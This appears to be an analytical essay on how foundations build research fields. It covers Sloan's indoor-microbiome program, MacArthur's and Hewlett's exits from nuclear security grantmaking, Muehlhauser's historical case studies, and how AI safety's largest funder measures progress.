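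None of these numbers measures what the researchers learned. Hicks and colleagues acknowledge this. Drawing on Kuhn's idea of a paradigm, they note that a network of coauthors may still lack shared standards for good research. Changes in method are better evidence. According to *microBEnet*, a 2014 paper on the same Sloan-funded project, early studies recorded only a few facts about each sample's surroundings, such as temperature and location. Newer ones routinely recorded 15 to 25, which makes it easier to compare results from different buildings.

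The most useful verdict came from a National Academies committee of experts that reviewed the whole subject. In *Microbiomes of the Built Environment* (2017), the committee concluded that knowledge of how indoor microbes, people and buildings affect one another was "not yet at an actionable level". After 13 years of funding, the field had hundreds of papers, a close network and better methods. A funder that looked only at the network would have missed that the research still didn't show architects how to design a healthier building.

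The community outlasted the program. In 2017 Sloan gave a final $1 million to a research centre in Oregon that it had supported since 2010, partly to help the centre find a lasting source of money. In the *Viruses in the Built Environment (VIBE) meeting report*, researchers credited Sloan with laying the groundwork for interdisciplinary research, but warned that they would have to show an effect on human health to keep their funding.

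In 2022, a team in North Carolina announced a five-year, $26 million grant from the National Science Foundation for a centre on indoor microbes, as UNC's *Wherever we go, microbes are with us* (2022) reports. Sloan had hoped for this kind of federal support, although by then the pandemic had given everyone a reason to care about what spreads indoors. Gordon Research Conferences has scheduled a meeting on the subject for 2027, and in 2025 it added a first seminar for early-career researchers.

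### How good is the evidence for the frameworks?

The cases show that a foundation can help a field grow and survive, but not that a field which scores well on a framework will solve its problem. Cao Yu and colleagues found relatively few comprehensive evaluations of field-building. *Evaluating for the Bigger Picture* (Kelly, Brown and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2015 survey of more than 120 foundations in which 83 percent reported that their evaluations weren't providing useful information for the field.

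Another weakness is that Bridgespan based its framework on fields that had already achieved change across a population, such as marriage equality and tobacco control, as Nothmann and colleagues explain. Studying successes can show what they had in common, but not whether failures had it too. If all ten successful fields had a shared agenda, but so did 30 of 40 unsuccessful ones, the agenda could seem essential to someone who studied only the successes. Yet fields with an agenda would have a 25 percent chance of success, compared with 20 percent for fields in general.

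Farnham and colleagues noticed some fields that had stalled, but people who already know that a field succeeded may judge its agenda or leadership more kindly. A fairer test would be to score a set of fields now, including some that no foundation is trying to build, and return to them in ten years. None of the evaluations described here compared a funded field with an unfunded one. Sloan's evaluators came closest, but they compared groups of authors rather than fields.

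A matching field for comparison would be hard to find, and foundations tend to pick subjects that already look promising. An evaluator could still compare several subjects that a foundation considered at the same time, including those it turned down.

### The argument over strategic philanthropy

Some critics object to planning and measuring itself. In 2014 John Kania, Mark Kramer and Patty Russell argued in *Strategic Philanthropy for a Complex World* that funders had relied too much on plans that try to predict results. Such plans can work when causes are well understood, but not when many people and institutions keep reacting to one another. They recommended "emergent strategy", in which a funder adjusts its approach as conditions change. Their criticism carried weight because Kramer, a consultant to foundations, had spent years promoting strategic philanthropy.

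Kramer went further in 2024, when he and Steve Phillips argued in *Where Strategic Philanthropy Went Wrong* that the approach had made little progress on the problems it set out to solve. They thought funders should have helped people solve their own problems instead of designing solutions for them.

Paul Brest's version of strategic philanthropy can answer much of the 2014 criticism, because it has funders check progress along the way, which gives them a chance to change course. The Strong Field Project shows that this is practical, because its leaders revised their written plan in 2011 and 2012 after feedback from participants and the evaluators, and could still measure outcomes at the end.

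This defence doesn't address the 2024 complaint about who makes the plan. The Blue Shield of California Foundation partly addressed that concern by spending a year listening to people in the field and giving ten of their leaders a role in writing the plan.

Zoë Stemm-Calderon, who runs the Raikes Foundation, told Nothmann and colleagues that some funders avoid field-building because it is hard to measure, while people who work on long-term change sometimes use complexity as an excuse not to measure anything.

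The critics are right that nobody can schedule a discovery, and a funder that rewards researchers for meeting a fixed plan may discourage them from following a surprising result. But a funder can write down the questions it hopes a research field will answer and what would count as an answer. If it later changes the questions, it can publish the old list and explain the change, so that others can judge whether it learned something or just changed its goals to fit the results.

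## What does MacArthur's exit from nuclear security show about how field-building ends?

The MacArthur Foundation, a large American grantmaker, did much of what supporters of strategic philanthropy recommend. It set dated goals for its nuclear grants, hired outside evaluators and published their findings, including the negative ones. It then left a field it had supported for about 40 years. The evaluation behind the exit covered only one strategy, not nuclear security as a whole.

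### Nuclear grants before the big bet

*Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking* (Benedict, Platz and Schlater) traces MacArthur's interest in nuclear security to the early 1980s, when the world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons. Kennette Benedict, who directed the foundation's peace and security program from 1991 to 2005, recalls that few young people were entering the field. Policy centred on deterrence, the idea that the threat of retaliation prevents an attack. Jerry Wiesner, a board member, thought graduate students and postdoctoral fellows would ask established scholars "rude questions". MacArthur started a formal program in 1984, paid for fellowships and independent research, and gave early support to centres at Stanford and Harvard that are now leaders in the field.

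The best-known result is the Nunn-Lugar program, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis 2013), a case study for Open Philanthropy, examines how much credit foundations deserve for it. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin proposed a similar measure but had to withdraw it. Ashton Carter of Harvard then briefed senators on *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a report that the Carnegie Corporation and MacArthur had helped to fund. A few weeks after the withdrawal, Congress passed a bill from Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar with many of the same provisions, and several senators who had opposed the first measure changed their votes.

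Nunn was already worried about Soviet weapons before he saw the report, and Soviet officials had come to Washington to ask for help. Soskis therefore thought a similar law might have passed without the foundations, but almost certainly later, when more weapons might have gone missing. His sources cover Carnegie's part in much more detail than MacArthur's. Estimates of the achievement's size also differ. Soskis cites 7,514 warheads dismantled or eliminated by 2009, while Benedict and colleagues report more than 28,000 deactivated in Russia.

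An evaluator in 1989 could have counted MacArthur's fellows and research centres, but could not have shown how they would lead to the dismantling of Soviet warheads, because that depended on the collapse of the Soviet Union. The grants were valuable because they had produced people who were ready when the collapse came.

### The big bet on fissile material

Julia Stasch took over MacArthur in 2014 and inherited 18 programs. Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* describes how she narrowed them to four "big bets", time-limited attempts at transformative change. One of these, Nuclear Challenges, aimed to end production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for nuclear weapons, and to eliminate existing stocks.

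Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020), in *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis*, set out the theory of change, which had four main steps:

1. Grantees would develop policy proposals, keep rival countries talking and become more capable.
2. Officials would become better informed and more willing to act.
3. By 2025, the "nuclear regime" would be stable. The term covers the treaties, rules and habits that restrain nuclear weapons.
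4. By 2030, countries would negotiate an agreement on weapons-usable material.

Donald Trump's election in 2016 made the third step much harder. MacArthur responded in 2017 by putting more money into protecting the regime, but kept the same approaches and largely the same expected outcomes.

Gienapp and colleagues worked for ORS Impact, a Seattle consultancy that MacArthur had hired in 2017. Between May 2019 and June 2020 they interviewed grantees, officials and other experts, surveyed grantees and funders, and analysed what members of Congress said and did about nuclear weapons. They also reviewed grant reports and data on stockpiles. Many of the intended outcomes were hard to count, so the team compared accounts from people in different positions (ORS Impact, 2021, methods annex).

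The first two steps had gone fairly well. Grantees had produced many credible proposals, and officials confirmed that they used them. The evaluators gave four examples of policies to which grantees had contributed:

- The US government closed an unfinished plant in South Carolina that was meant to turn surplus plutonium into reactor fuel. Grantees had spent years arguing that it was dangerous and too expensive.
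- Congress began to fund research on running naval reactors on uranium that is unsuitable for weapons, starting at $5 million a year.
- Japan acknowledged that it needed to reduce its plutonium stock, and later adopted some of one grantee's specific recommendations.
- Finland's nuclear regulator worked with a grantee on a new way to keep track of buried nuclear waste.

Some of the evidence was weaker. MacArthur had paid for fellows to work in congressional offices, and senators who had hosted one introduced 13 of the 15 nuclear bills in the most recent Senate. But a senator who asks for a nuclear policy fellow is probably already interested in the subject, and the evaluators said they couldn't tell how much difference the fellows had made.

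The evaluators found no clear "line of sight" to the later steps, meaning progress that made those steps likely. The numbers of nuclear-armed countries and weapons hadn't changed much, but the United States had left three major agreements and the regime was "considerably weaker" than in 2015. The world's stock of highly enriched uranium fell from about 1,370 tonnes in 2015 to 1,315 in 2019, although each estimate could be wrong by more than 120 tonnes. The plutonium stock rose slightly. The evaluators couldn't connect any of these changes to the grants.

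They offered several explanations, including a hostile political climate and data too weak to show the grants' effects. They also found faults in the plan. It didn't define how stable the regime had to be, and many grantees had known little about the strategy when they received their money. The plan also relied on informing officials, although political leaders make the biggest decisions and may need public pressure to change course. The evaluators described MacArthur as well placed to protect the regime and recommended that it revise the strategy rather than leave the field.

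### The decision to leave

MacArthur decided at the end of 2020 to stop its nuclear grantmaking, according to Kalionzes and Schlater, two of the program's senior officers. It told grantees in February 2021. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater explained that the foundation could not see how to reach its goals within the time it had allowed.

That explains why MacArthur gave up on the strategy, but it is a weaker reason for leaving the field. In its summary of the evaluation, the MacArthur Foundation warns that the evaluation didn't assess the wider nuclear field or grantees' work in general, and calls any broader use of the findings "a misuse of this report". The foundation could have dropped its goal for fissile material and kept funding other nuclear work, as it had before 2015.

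The timing also meant that MacArthur never tested its plan under the conditions it assumed. Gienapp and colleagues note that the 2025 date depended on Americans electing a president in 2020 who supported the nuclear regime, and that stabilising the regime would then take the president's entire term. Joe Biden, who was much more favourable to arms control than Trump, won that election, but MacArthur made its decision before he took office. The evaluators had warned, however, that a Biden victory wouldn't undo the damage to relations with Russia or restore the agreements Trump had left.

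MacArthur also had reasons to leave the field that were unrelated to the quality of nuclear research. It had always intended its big bets to end, and its president, John Palfrey, told Inside Philanthropy that a foundation must close programs if it wants to change with the times and support different groups. That is a reasonable way to run a foundation.

### The capstone

MacArthur spent a further $30 million on a three-year "capstone" to strengthen the field before it left. It made its last grant decisions in June 2022 and planned its last payments for the end of 2023, with all projects due to finish by mid-2024.

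The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) draws on a document review, counts of publications and events, and 62 interviews with 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024. About half the interviews were with grantees and the rest with outside experts and funders. The report rates the capstone's four "pillars" on a scale from no progress, through some progress and mixed progress, to good progress.

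| Pillar | Aim | Grants | Rating | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivate | Bring in new people and organisations | $5.5 million | Mixed | Grantees introduced 33 new diversity policies and practices, but a few said that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave |
| Innovate | Challenge deterrence theory | $4.3 million | Some | Grantees built a more varied research network, but were still working on the new scholarship |
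| Lead | Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power | $3.1 million | Some | Grantees understood the different sides better, but distrust continued |
| Preserve | Support the field's core organisations | $12.8 million | Good | Nearly half of the ten grantees found some replacement money, and most worried about the future |

The "good" rating for Preserve is surprising because more than half of its grantees had found no replacement funding. The pillar's stated goal was to offer core organisations flexible support, which MacArthur could do simply by making the grants. The intended outcome, that those organisations would replace MacArthur's funding over the long term, was more demanding. A reader who saw only the rating could easily think they had replaced it.

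MacArthur and others give different totals for the foundation's nuclear grants because the totals cover different periods and programs. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* page gives the largest figure.

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $460 million | Three decades of nuclear security grants, apparently before the big bet |
| $100.8 million | 228 grants to 88 organisations from October 2014 to June 2020, including some made before the board approved the strategy in December 2015 |
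| About $30 million | The whole capstone, with 52 grants |
| Nearly $26 million | The part of the capstone spent on the four pillars |
| $130.2 million | The big bet and capstone together, as Inside Philanthropy reports |

### What happened to the grantees?

Alexandra Toma, who led a network of peace and security funders, made a careful early estimate of how much funding the field would lose. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022), she put MacArthur's nuclear grants at about $15 million a year between 2014 and 2020. Longview Philanthropy, a newer funder, expected to give about $10 million a year, so the field's total philanthropic funding would fall by roughly $5 million a year, from $47 million to $42 million, once MacArthur's capstone ended.

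The estimated gap depends on the figure used for MacArthur's annual grants. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* put the big bet's grants at around $20 million a year, which would double the gap to $10 million. Dividing $100.8 million by the period that total covers gives about $17.5 million a year, and a gap between $5 million and $10 million.

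Total funding also doesn't show which organisations lose money. Longview's money could fill most of the gap in the total but go to different organisations. Toma called MacArthur a "keystone" funder because it supported some of the largest groups as well as several that had few other major donors. She had "very high confidence" that its exit would cause a massive and possibly irreversible loss of experts. But she also saw a chance for some groups to merge or close, and thought certain funders kept weak organisations alive out of loyalty or inertia.

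Later accounts were mixed. Rachel Bronson, who ran the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, told Inside Philanthropy that the exit was proving disruptive. John Tierney of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation said his organisation was stable and would adjust. The article doesn't name any group that closed. In the MacArthur Foundation's capstone evaluation, a couple of the core organisations thought they or the field were in crisis, most were anxious but hopeful, and a couple were confident.

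The evaluators finished their interviews just as the last projects were ending, so they couldn't learn how grantees would manage in 2025 and 2026. In a survey of 158 people by Ploughshares, a fund that supports nuclear disarmament, two-thirds named declining funding as the field's top challenge. The survey probably missed many people who had already left the field. Testing Toma's prediction would require tracking the experts MacArthur supported to see how many still work on nuclear weapons.

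### A failed strategy, a weak field, or a dependent one?

MacArthur's exit is not enough to show that its strategy failed, that the field was weak or that the field depended too much on one funder. Each of these judgements needs its own evidence.

There is fairly strong evidence that by 2020 MacArthur's strategy was well off course for its 2025 and 2030 goals, although it had achieved many of its short-term ones. But the strategy could have failed even in a strong field, because better-organised grantees might still have been unable to keep Trump in the nuclear agreements.

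The main evidence that the field was weak is the capstone evaluation, which applied the Strong Field Framework and found little shared identity, limited public support, leaders who had been in place for decades and too little money. Some of these problems were older than the exit. Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, described the field as small, fragile and declining even before MacArthur withdrew. MacArthur and four other funders had launched N Square years earlier, and its report *After Eight* says those funders already saw the field as "small, siloed, and shrinking".

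MacArthur's own choices may partly explain the field's weaker shared identity. The evaluators attributed it in part to a division between older groups focused on arms control and newer ones focused on climate change and diversity. The capstone had funded work on both of those newer subjects. A weaker shared identity may be acceptable if the newer groups bring better ideas.

The evaluators cited the field's large output of publications and events as evidence of its main strength, which they said had helped to build a "vast knowledge base". Like the article counts in early mathematics, that output measures activity, so it doesn't show whether researchers have found out when deterrence works.

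Toma's figures imply that MacArthur supplied about a third of the field's philanthropic funding, while Rohlfing cites MacArthur's own estimate of around 45 percent. The estimates may cover different years or define the field differently. Either share is large enough for one board's decision to affect the whole field.

Dependence on a few funders can also weaken a field. Gienapp and colleagues reported that with so few funders, groups could come to see collaboration as a threat to their own funding. When a funder pays for meetings to encourage cooperation, competition for its grants may discourage that cooperation.

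### How Hewlett left

The Hewlett Foundation had left the same field a few years earlier, after making 128 grants worth $24.7 million through its Nuclear Security Initiative between 2008 and 2014. It hired the same consultancy, ORS Impact, to review the work in *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), which drew on 35 interviews and 720 reports from grantees and program officers, among other sources.

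Hewlett's clearest success was its contribution to New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia. Its grants allowed Ploughshares to coordinate the campaign for the treaty, and also paid for communications training and advocacy. People in the field saw the campaign as a key reason the treaty was adopted, though the evaluators didn't think Hewlett was solely responsible. Hewlett also supported the creation of a code of conduct for companies that sell nuclear power plants.

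Hewlett's system for measuring progress was less successful. The foundation set more than 100 policy targets in seven years, and program officers judged that over 80 percent of grants had met theirs. The evaluators questioned how candid grantees' reports were, since admitting failure could put future funding at risk. They also found that Hewlett had kept a target for ratifying a nuclear test ban after the political opportunity had passed. They advised funders to pay more attention to intermediate changes, such as better relationships with officials.

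MacArthur's experience shows the limits of that advice. Its grantees built good relationships and produced useful proposals while the treaties they wanted to protect were collapsing. Intermediate results like these help a funder only if it has good reason to think they will lead to the final goal.

Hewlett always intended its initiative to be temporary, but it didn't set an end date at the start. Other funders found its departure abrupt and opaque, and said they felt "blindsided" after years of close collaboration. MacArthur handled its exit better. It gave grantees about three years to prepare, and many of them praised its communication. Even so, MacArthur's staff told the capstone evaluators that a foundation should have a concrete exit plan from the beginning.

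Hewlett's exit was also easier for the field to absorb than MacArthur's. Hewlett had been giving about $3.5 million a year, and MacArthur increased its own nuclear grants soon afterwards. When MacArthur left, there was no larger foundation to take its place.

### When should a funder stop?

A funder could leave when it has reached its goal, when the field can survive without it, or on a date it has chosen in advance.

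Reaching the goal is the most satisfying endpoint for a funder, but it suits problems that stay solved. Gienapp and colleagues pointed out that a stable nuclear regime needs constant upkeep, so a funder could reach its goal in 2025 and lose it in 2027. New START, for example, couldn't be extended past February 2026. Success can also be invisible, because a funder can't count the wars its grants prevented the way it can count treaties. Krepon argued in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that in arms control, what doesn't happen matters as much as what does.

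Setting an end date makes a funder review its work and frees money for other causes. Amir Pasic, who studies philanthropy at Indiana University, told Inside Philanthropy that a short burst of money can suit an urgent problem. But an end date doesn't show how long the problem will take to solve. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said people have been trying to end the production of weapons material since the 1960s, and thought it unrealistic to expect a breakthrough in five to ten years.

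For a problem that needs permanent attention, a field that can survive without its original funder is the best endpoint of the three. Biomedical engineering survived after the Whitaker Foundation closed, but universities and federal agencies had good reasons to pay for it. Fewer institutions have such reasons to fund nuclear security, particularly research that criticises government policy. A funder should therefore find out who would take over before it announces an exit date. It could publish the share of each major grantee's budget that it provides, and reduce that share over several years while other donors join. If none do, the funder knows that leaving will shrink the field, and can decide whether its next program justifies that loss.

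### Does needing a funder mean the work is worthless?

AI safety relies heavily on one funder, as nuclear security did before MacArthur's exit. The argument that a field has no intellectual worth if it can't survive without its main funder, because other people would pay for anything valuable, would therefore count against both fields.

The argument fails for research whose benefits go to everyone. If a study helps prevent a nuclear war, people who paid nothing gain as much as those who funded it, so each potential funder has a reason to let others pay. Governments can afford the work but may not want it. Toma contrasts the $42 million a year she expected from philanthropy with the $63.4 billion the US government spends on nuclear weapons, and argues that philanthropy should pay for a check on governments.

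*Soviet Nuclear Fission* is a direct counterexample. Foundations helped pay for it, and it persuaded senators to support a measure much like one they had opposed a few weeks earlier. The report was valuable because Soviet weapons were at risk, which would have been true whoever paid for it. Soskis didn't establish whether Carter's team could have done the work on university money alone.

An organisation's survival is no better a test of its worth. If Toma is right that some funders support weak organisations out of habit, a group can last for decades without producing anything useful.

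But dependence on one funder removes a safeguard. When many funders support a field, people with different standards judge its work, and a researcher rejected by one funder can try another. A dominant funder's mistakes are harder to correct, and researchers have good reason not to point them out. This is a reason for outsiders to examine the research more closely, but it doesn't show whether the research is sound.

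MacArthur's record in nuclear security is mixed. In the 1980s it funded young scholars to challenge a field that was stuck on deterrence. Researchers it supported later developed the idea that rivals could make themselves safer by working together, which helped to inspire the Nunn-Lugar program. Yet in 2021 MacArthur was again paying people to challenge deterrence theory. The theory may have lasted because it is right, or because too few people in influential positions wanted to test it. To find out, a funder could list the strongest objections to deterrence from the 1980s and check which ones researchers have since answered.

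## What did AI safety's largest funder take from the history of other fields?

Before it made AI safety a priority, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) studied what earlier foundations had achieved. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, read a casebook of 100 admired foundation projects and described it in a post that Open Philanthropy later republished. Some of the projects impressed him, particularly those in medical research. But the book left out failures and often made only a weak case that the foundation had caused the success. Karnofsky thought nobody could use it to learn what had worked in philanthropy and what hadn't.

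Open Philanthropy hired historians to do better, and this effort produced Soskis's work on the Nunn-Lugar program. But the organisation still looked mainly for successes. Its *History of Philanthropy* page describes a focus on cases that seem, at first glance, to be strong examples of major impact. In HistPhil's *Philanthropy and Historical Research* (2015), Soskis asked whether the historical record limits what anyone can claim about a foundation's influence.

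### Muehlhauser's report

Luke Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations devoted to AI risk, before joining Open Philanthropy. His *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) examines how young fields of research and advocacy grew, especially where philanthropists had tried to grow them. He chose cases partly because they resembled AI risk research as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016, and partly because good histories of them existed.

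He reached two main conclusions. The first was that funders have already tried most of the obvious methods for building a young field, and that these methods often work. In academic fields, these methods include workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships, research centres and requests for proposals, in which a funder announces what it wants to support and invites researchers to apply. The second was that fields differ greatly in who pays for them, how actively funders steer them, and how much of their growth comes from deliberate effort.

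| Field | Main sources of money | A sign of growth or influence |
|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | Foundations and a federal agency | Most medical schools came to require a course |
| Law and economics | Foundations and companies | By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended a training seminar |
| American geriatrics | A few large funders, including the John A. Hartford Foundation, which gave $451 million by 2012 | Licensing agencies added questions on geriatrics to medical exams |
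| American environmentalism | Mostly individuals and small donors | The Sierra Club grew from 16,500 members in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985 |
| Cryonics | Largely philanthropists | Companies had preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s |

Luck mattered too. Environmental groups played almost no part in passing the 1969 law that requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects, but they later found they could sue under it, and it became one of their most important tools.

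### What the bioethics figures measure

Muehlhauser studied bioethics most thoroughly. American doctors had long been the presumed authorities on medical ethics. From the 1960s, several research scandals and new treatments such as heart transplants raised questions that most doctors didn't want to spend time on. Philosophers, theologians and other scholars took up those questions full-time, and government commissions and courts turned to these new bioethicists when they needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s.

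Philanthropists paid for much of the early growth of bioethics. The Rockefeller Foundation helped to start the Hastings Center, the field's first major institute. The Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Muehlhauser estimates that philanthropic funding totaled $10 million to $20 million by the end of the 1970s. His impression was that the field would have grown much more slowly without this money, though he found it hard to be sure.

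According to a history by Robert Baker, which Muehlhauser quotes at length, in 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required students to take a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent of schools did. Hospital ethics committees spread even faster. A 1983 survey of larger hospitals found committees in 4.3 percent of them, and by 1985, 60 percent of hospitals had one.

These figures show that schools and hospitals had accepted bioethics as a subject and bioethicists as its authorities, but they are little evidence of whether bioethicists had good answers. A presidential commission had encouraged hospitals to set up committees and had published a model law for doing so. The new courses needed a textbook, and since there had been no market for one before, teachers used what was available, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* by Beauchamp and Childress. Students learned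 to reason from its principles of autonomy, justice, avoiding harm and doing good, and probably would have even if someone could have written a better book.

Baker's comparison with Europe supports this reading. British and Dutch medical societies kept their authority over medical ethics, which left less room for bioethicists. Bioethicists had much less influence there than in the United States, though their arguments were presumably just as good.

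Baker does report that the committees had one practical benefit, which was to ease the moral distress that chaotic decision-making had caused. A historian could check whether the field also made intellectual progress by tracing which answers bioethicists gave up, and why, on questions from the 1970s such as who should receive scarce dialysis treatment. Muehlhauser didn't attempt this, but he notes that people still debate whether the bioethicists' takeover was good overall.

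He also reports that the early laws and court decisions still have an outsized effect, although bioethicists' views have probably become more varied. If AI safety fills a similar gap, its first ideas could last just as long, even if no one has tested them properly.

### Two fields that stayed small

Cryonics preserves people at low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to use tiny machines to build almost anything atom by atom. Neither has attracted much money or scientific attention, and Muehlhauser saw similar problems in both. Their advocates courted the public before doing much technical work and spoke dismissively of scientists in the closest established fields, cryobiology and chemistry.

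Those scientists pushed back. According to one cryonicist's account, which Muehlhauser warns may be biased, cryobiologists blocked cryonicists from joining their professional societies and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. When the US government created a national nanotechnology program, it largely excluded Eric Drexler, who had launched the field.

Muehlhauser was very uncertain whether any of this made a difference, since both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims are doubtful. That possibility is a problem for anyone who judges a research field by its growth. The scientists' hostility kept people from wasting money and careers if nobody can ever revive the preserved or build the machines, but it did real damage if the claims are sound. A funder has to judge the claims themselves to know which is true, because membership figures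 don't show it.

### The conservative lawyers who changed their plan

The conservative legal movement is a better example of a field correcting itself. Muehlhauser relies mainly on a history by Steven Teles. The movement's first public-interest law firms organised themselves by region, which tied them to local businesses that abandoned free-market principles whenever state intervention suited them. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation that criticised almost everything the movement had built in the law. He wanted the movement to depend less on business, compete intellectually in universities, and spend less on work that was easy to count but ineffective, such as amicus briefs (arguments that outsiders submit to a court).

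Many conservative foundations took the advice. By the 1990s, they had moved money from the activities Horowitz had criticised to newer organisations, including the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers and law students. Two law firms from the second generation brought significant cases to the Supreme Court and won some. Teles found that no firm from the first generation came close to this record.

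The movement's ideas also changed. After decades of debate, conservative scholars dropped judicial restraint as their guiding theory, then original intent, and settled for the time being on "original meaning". Of Muehlhauser's cases, this is the clearest example of people giving up positions after argument. However, a theory that wins a debate among allies may still be wrong.

Teles credits funders who paid for long arguments without expecting quick results and trusted their own judgement of people over narrow measurement. They made many bets and learned from how they turned out. Those funders could eventually see which lawyers won in court, but alignment researchers have no similar test to settle their disagreements.

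### How strong is the evidence?

Muehlhauser acknowledged that most of this work was quick. He read or skimmed more than 50 book-length histories, but wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement. He warned that even his account of bioethics might be substantially wrong. For the other cases, he mostly gave no sources for particular claims, and he thought those impressions were even more likely to be mistaken.

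Like Bridgespan's framework, the conclusion that the obvious methods "often work" rests mostly on fields that succeeded. Historians seldom write books about fields that never took off, so choosing cases with good histories makes failures easy to miss. The two slow-growing fields he included help a little, but he didn't check whether their funders had tried the same methods.

Muehlhauser counts a method as working if the field becomes larger or more influential. That is reasonable, since he set out to study growth. His answer is plausible, but it leaves open whether the same methods help researchers find things out.

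### The plan came first

Open Philanthropy was already using several of these methods when Muehlhauser published his report, so it probably took more reassurance than guidance from the history.

In 2015 Open Philanthropy contributed $1.186 million to a request for proposals from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Most of the program's money came from Elon Musk, and the institute funded 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), a page from the charity evaluator where Open Philanthropy began, describes the grant as a chance to do "early-stage field-building". The most significant risk it lists is that the research might contribute nothing useful. Staff didn't expect to be able to judge with confidence how well the projects were going, but planned to track publications and conference presentations.

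The following year, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky proposed funding academic centres, requests for proposals, workshops and fellowships. His plan also included the search for past cases. In the near term, he largely aimed to get more people, particularly those with strong technical backgrounds, thinking about how to reduce the risks. He thought a larger field could be valuable even if the work he funded proved useless, though he expected to do best by supporting people whose work was good. He also worried that exaggerated media coverage could make AI researchers hostile, and wanted leading researchers closely involved. Muehlhauser later drew much the same lesson from cryonics.

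In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5.56 million over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It hoped that the centre would draw in more researchers, help existing ones do better work, and secure a place for AI safety within mainstream AI research. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) cites an unfinished "investigation of field-building", apparently Muehlhauser's, which suggested that new centres were very common in successful efforts. Staff also forecast a 50 percent chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation among the funder's technical advisers. The forecast covered the centre's size and standing, but no research question. Open Philanthropy later renewed the grant with almost $12 million.

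### Something to measure

Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, explained the strategy in a talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017). He argued that the world would cope better with very powerful AI if professionals had already spent years working on the problems and criticising each other's work. Professors would take on students, who would produce many of the new ideas, and workshops would help everyone discuss which questions mattered most. He wanted the field to get better as well as bigger. But nobody can run repeated experiments on the long-term future, so he found it hard to tell whether any grant was helping. Field growth, he said, at least "gives us something to measure and track". This helps to explain why AI safety funders still report so many figures on growth.

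Eighteen months into the Future of Life Institute projects, Open Philanthropy reported that the success of its grant was hard to assess because the money was mainly meant to help the field grow. Grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Staff had become more worried that some researchers would relabel as AI safety work they would have done anyway. The review mostly avoided naming projects, to protect reputations, so other researchers couldn't learn from it which work had disappointed.

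### From fellowships to research questions

Open Philanthropy's fellowship for PhD students began with seven people, according to Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018). Four more classes brought the total to 40 by 2022, at an expected cost of about $8.6 million. In 2021, Open Philanthropy chose only 4 of 397 applicants. According to its *AI Fellowship* page, it gave fellows a broad mandate to work out for themselves which research would be most valuable. It also wanted them to form a community with a culture of trust and debate. The page lists the program as on pause.

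Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for proposals was more specific about the research itself. It asked for projects in four areas: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, understanding the inner workings of neural networks, and making AI systems truthful and honest. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million, and grantees had to submit a progress report every six months and a final report. Readers could compare those reports with the proposals to see what each researcher had hoped to learn and what they had learned. The public list of awards gives recipients' names and a total of $15.7 million. Only two of the 23 people listed were working on measuring and forecasting risks, the area that Open Philanthropy thought could help it direct later research.

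In policy, the funder often didn't know which goals to support. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), Muehlhauser wrote that tighter regulation might reduce catastrophic risks or might increase them. He therefore funded research that could clarify the goals, as well as scholarships, career advice and institutions. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen gave the same reason for the early focus on academic research and training. They considered it a strength that many grantees had disagreed about both the risks and the remedies.

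Critics doubt that the field is so open. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a community whose recruitment and research reinforce each other through online forums, career advice, forecasting, papers and prizes. If that is right, the people a fellowship brings in also become the ones who judge which ideas are good. Funding people who disagree gives some protection against this, but only if they also disagree about the beliefs that drew them into the field.

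## What do AI safety funders report as progress?

In his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, lists the organisation's biggest successes. He reports that its global health grants saved over 100,000 lives, its farm animal grants improved the lives of over 3 billion animals, and its housing grantees won reforms that should allow hundreds of thousands of new homes. For AI safety, he describes effects on the field rather than on people or animals, crediting Coefficient Giving with having "jumpstarted the field" and with supporting people who went on to do "field-defining work".

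Most of what AI safety funders publish is similar. The table sorts the main figures from three of Coefficient Giving's public accounts: the letter, Berger's earlier report *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025), and *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a September 2026 post by its president, Emily Oehlsen.

| Kind | What Coefficient Giving reported | Step |
|---|---|---|
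| Money | $168 million committed in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Input |
| Grants | More than 200 technical safety grants in 2025 | Input |
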